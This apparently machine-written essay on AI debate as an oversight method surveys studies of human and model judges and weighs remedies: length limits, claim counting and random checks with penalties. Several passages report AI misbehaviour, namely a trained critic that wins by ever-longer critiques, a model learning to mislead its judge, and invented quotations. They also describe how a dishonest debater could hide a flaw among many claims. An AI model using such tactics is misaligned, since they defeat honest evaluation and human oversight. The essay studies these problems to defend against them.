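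Judges may also begin with the wrong belief. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 with 70.1 per cent accuracy after a debate, while models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 per cent. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied 507 human judges on topics such as supersonic aircraft in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Debates with three turns of at most 100 words per side raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. A single adviser assigned to argue for either answer did not help. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's seemed to fall from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent.

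The clearest evidence about unlimited length comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which describes training a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. In early trials without word limits, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. The researchers attribute this to the judge's preference for length, but the longer critiques may also have contained more objections.

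With limits of up to 150 words, the training worked much better. The model's accuracy reached 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when an answer key replaced the judge. Without a critic, accuracy later fell as the model learned to mislead the judge. Even with these limits, the critic often invented quotations when the researchers weakened the judge, and the judge was easily swayed.

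None of these experiments appears to have varied only the number of claims. Liu and colleagues came closest by giving one side an extra reason and more words. Their 369 human judges read debates about detective stories and tried to identify the culprit. The wordier side gained 11.1 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.8 to 22.3, so the experiment does not establish an effect. Four tactics combined, including jargon and fallacies, shifted verdicts by a statistically reliable 8.6 points.

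That figure may overstate how well such tactics usually work, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the tactic moved at least one of six model judges and moved none the other way. Adding one reason is also a much smaller change than making 30 claims against 3.

### Limiting what each side can say

Equal length limits are the best-tested remedy for a debater who says too much. The 2026 training experiment shows that they can prevent a critic from winning by length, and they are easy to enforce. They may matter less for some newer judges, since Norman and colleagues found little length bias in ordinary comparisons and Soumik found that the direction of the bias differed between models. However, a short reply may not have room to explain a subtle mistake, which the training researchers saw as a drawback of their own limits.

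A word limit also restricts the number of claims only indirectly. B can fit ten 15-word claims into 150 words. A may need all 150 words to show that one claim is false, because refuting an invented figure usually takes longer than stating it. Equal limits can therefore favour the less careful debater, unless A is allowed to choose one claim to challenge and the judge gives real weight to the result.

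The judge can limit the number of claims by asking each side for its best few. A judge who can check 10 claims could allow each side up to five and check them all. A would make the same three claims, and B would have good reason to choose five of its six sound ones. The limit might not make the debaters much less persuasive, since lists of the two or three best reasons did better than lists of ten in the experiments on averaging.

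This remedy depends on debaters knowing which of their arguments are best. Khan and colleagues examined debates in which human judges had chosen the wrong answer. In 67 per cent of them, the debater with the right answer had chosen quotations poorly. A strict limit would make such choices more damaging. It also wouldn't suit an argument that needs 30 steps, because the judge would never see all of it.

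### Counting and scoring claims differently

A judge can merge restatements before scoring, so that saying three times that the exam raises grades counts once. Jiang and colleagues automated something similar for model-written biographies. Their program never selects two claims if one implies the other. Among the remaining combinations, it looks for the one with the greatest total weight, where each claim's weight is

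*w* = −log(probability that the claim is true, given only obvious facts about the subject).

A claim with a 99 per cent chance of being true on that basis gets a weight of about 0.01, and one with a 10 per cent chance gets about 2.3. Truisms therefore add almost nothing to the score, while a surprising claim adds more, but only if it passes a later check. In the paper's tests, this weighting made it much harder to raise scores by repeating claims or stating the obvious.

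Merging takes little effort, but the program would keep both of two claims that rest on the same flawed survey if neither implies the other. The judge has to ask for sources to discover this overlap. Deciding what counts as one argument is also difficult, as the legal experiment with model advocates showed.

Scoring each claim separately should make weak claims easier to notice among strong ones. It also makes the judge consider whether each claim is true on first hearing it, which gave people some protection against the effect of later repetition. Liu and colleagues offer indirect support, finding that judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who did not. The judges who cited it may have been more careful to begin with, so the comparison doesn't show that asking other judges to cite such evidence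 would help.

This remedy takes the most work, because B's 30 claims require ten times as much checking as A's three. Several judges could divide the claims, but if each checked at most 10, it would take four judges to check all 33. They would still have to combine their scores. Adding the scores makes sense when the claims are independent reasons of similar strength, but when each claim depends on the one before it, adding would give almost full marks to an argument that fails because of one bad step.

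### Random checks with penalties

The judge can make unsound claims unprofitable without checking them all. Suppose a claim earns one point if the judge does not refute it and costs *P* points if the judge does. If the judge checks each claim with probability *c*, an unsound claim earns on average

(1 − *c*) − *c* × *P*.

This is negative when *P* is greater than (1 − *c*)/*c*. The judge checks 7 of B's 30 claims, so *c* is 7/30, and with any penalty above about 3.3 points, an unsound claim lowers B's score on average. With a penalty of 4, B's 30 claims would score 24.4 − 4 × 5.6 = 2.0 on average, which is less than A's 3. B's six sound claims alone would score 6, so B would do better to leave out the other 24. The judge would then have time to check all nine remaining claims.

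A fixed penalty deters less as the list grows. If B made 300 claims and the judge still checked seven, the penalty would have to exceed 42 points. The judge should therefore announce a penalty that rises with the number of claims. The penalty also has to be higher if B is unsure which claims are sound. With 30 claims and a penalty of 4, B would still benefit from including a claim that B thought had only a 15 per cent chance of being sound. To discourage claims that B considers more likely wrong than right, the judge would need a penalty of about 7.6.

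Debaters could also state their confidence in each claim. Barnes and Christiano describe a claim that the honest debater rates as 98 per cent likely and the dishonest one as 99.99 per cent likely. If the judge picks whoever was closer to the truth, the overconfident debater wins 98 per cent of the time. They therefore scored debaters by how much probability each had given to the correct answer. On a natural logarithmic scale, the dishonest debater scores 0.02 more than the honest one when the claim is true and 5.3 less when it is false, and so does worse on average.

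These calculations assume that checks are accurate and that debaters respond to the penalties. Reliable checks helped in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where a program verified quotations. Model judges were less accurate when debaters could make arguments without verified quotations, because lying was then easier. A judge who mistakes sound claims for unsound ones would punish honest debaters for speaking. Penalties also do little to deter a debater from hiding a single flaw among 1,000 necessary claims. With 10 random checks per debate, the dishonest debater would escape 99 times in 100, and the penalty would have to be at least 99 times the reward for winning to deter the attempt.
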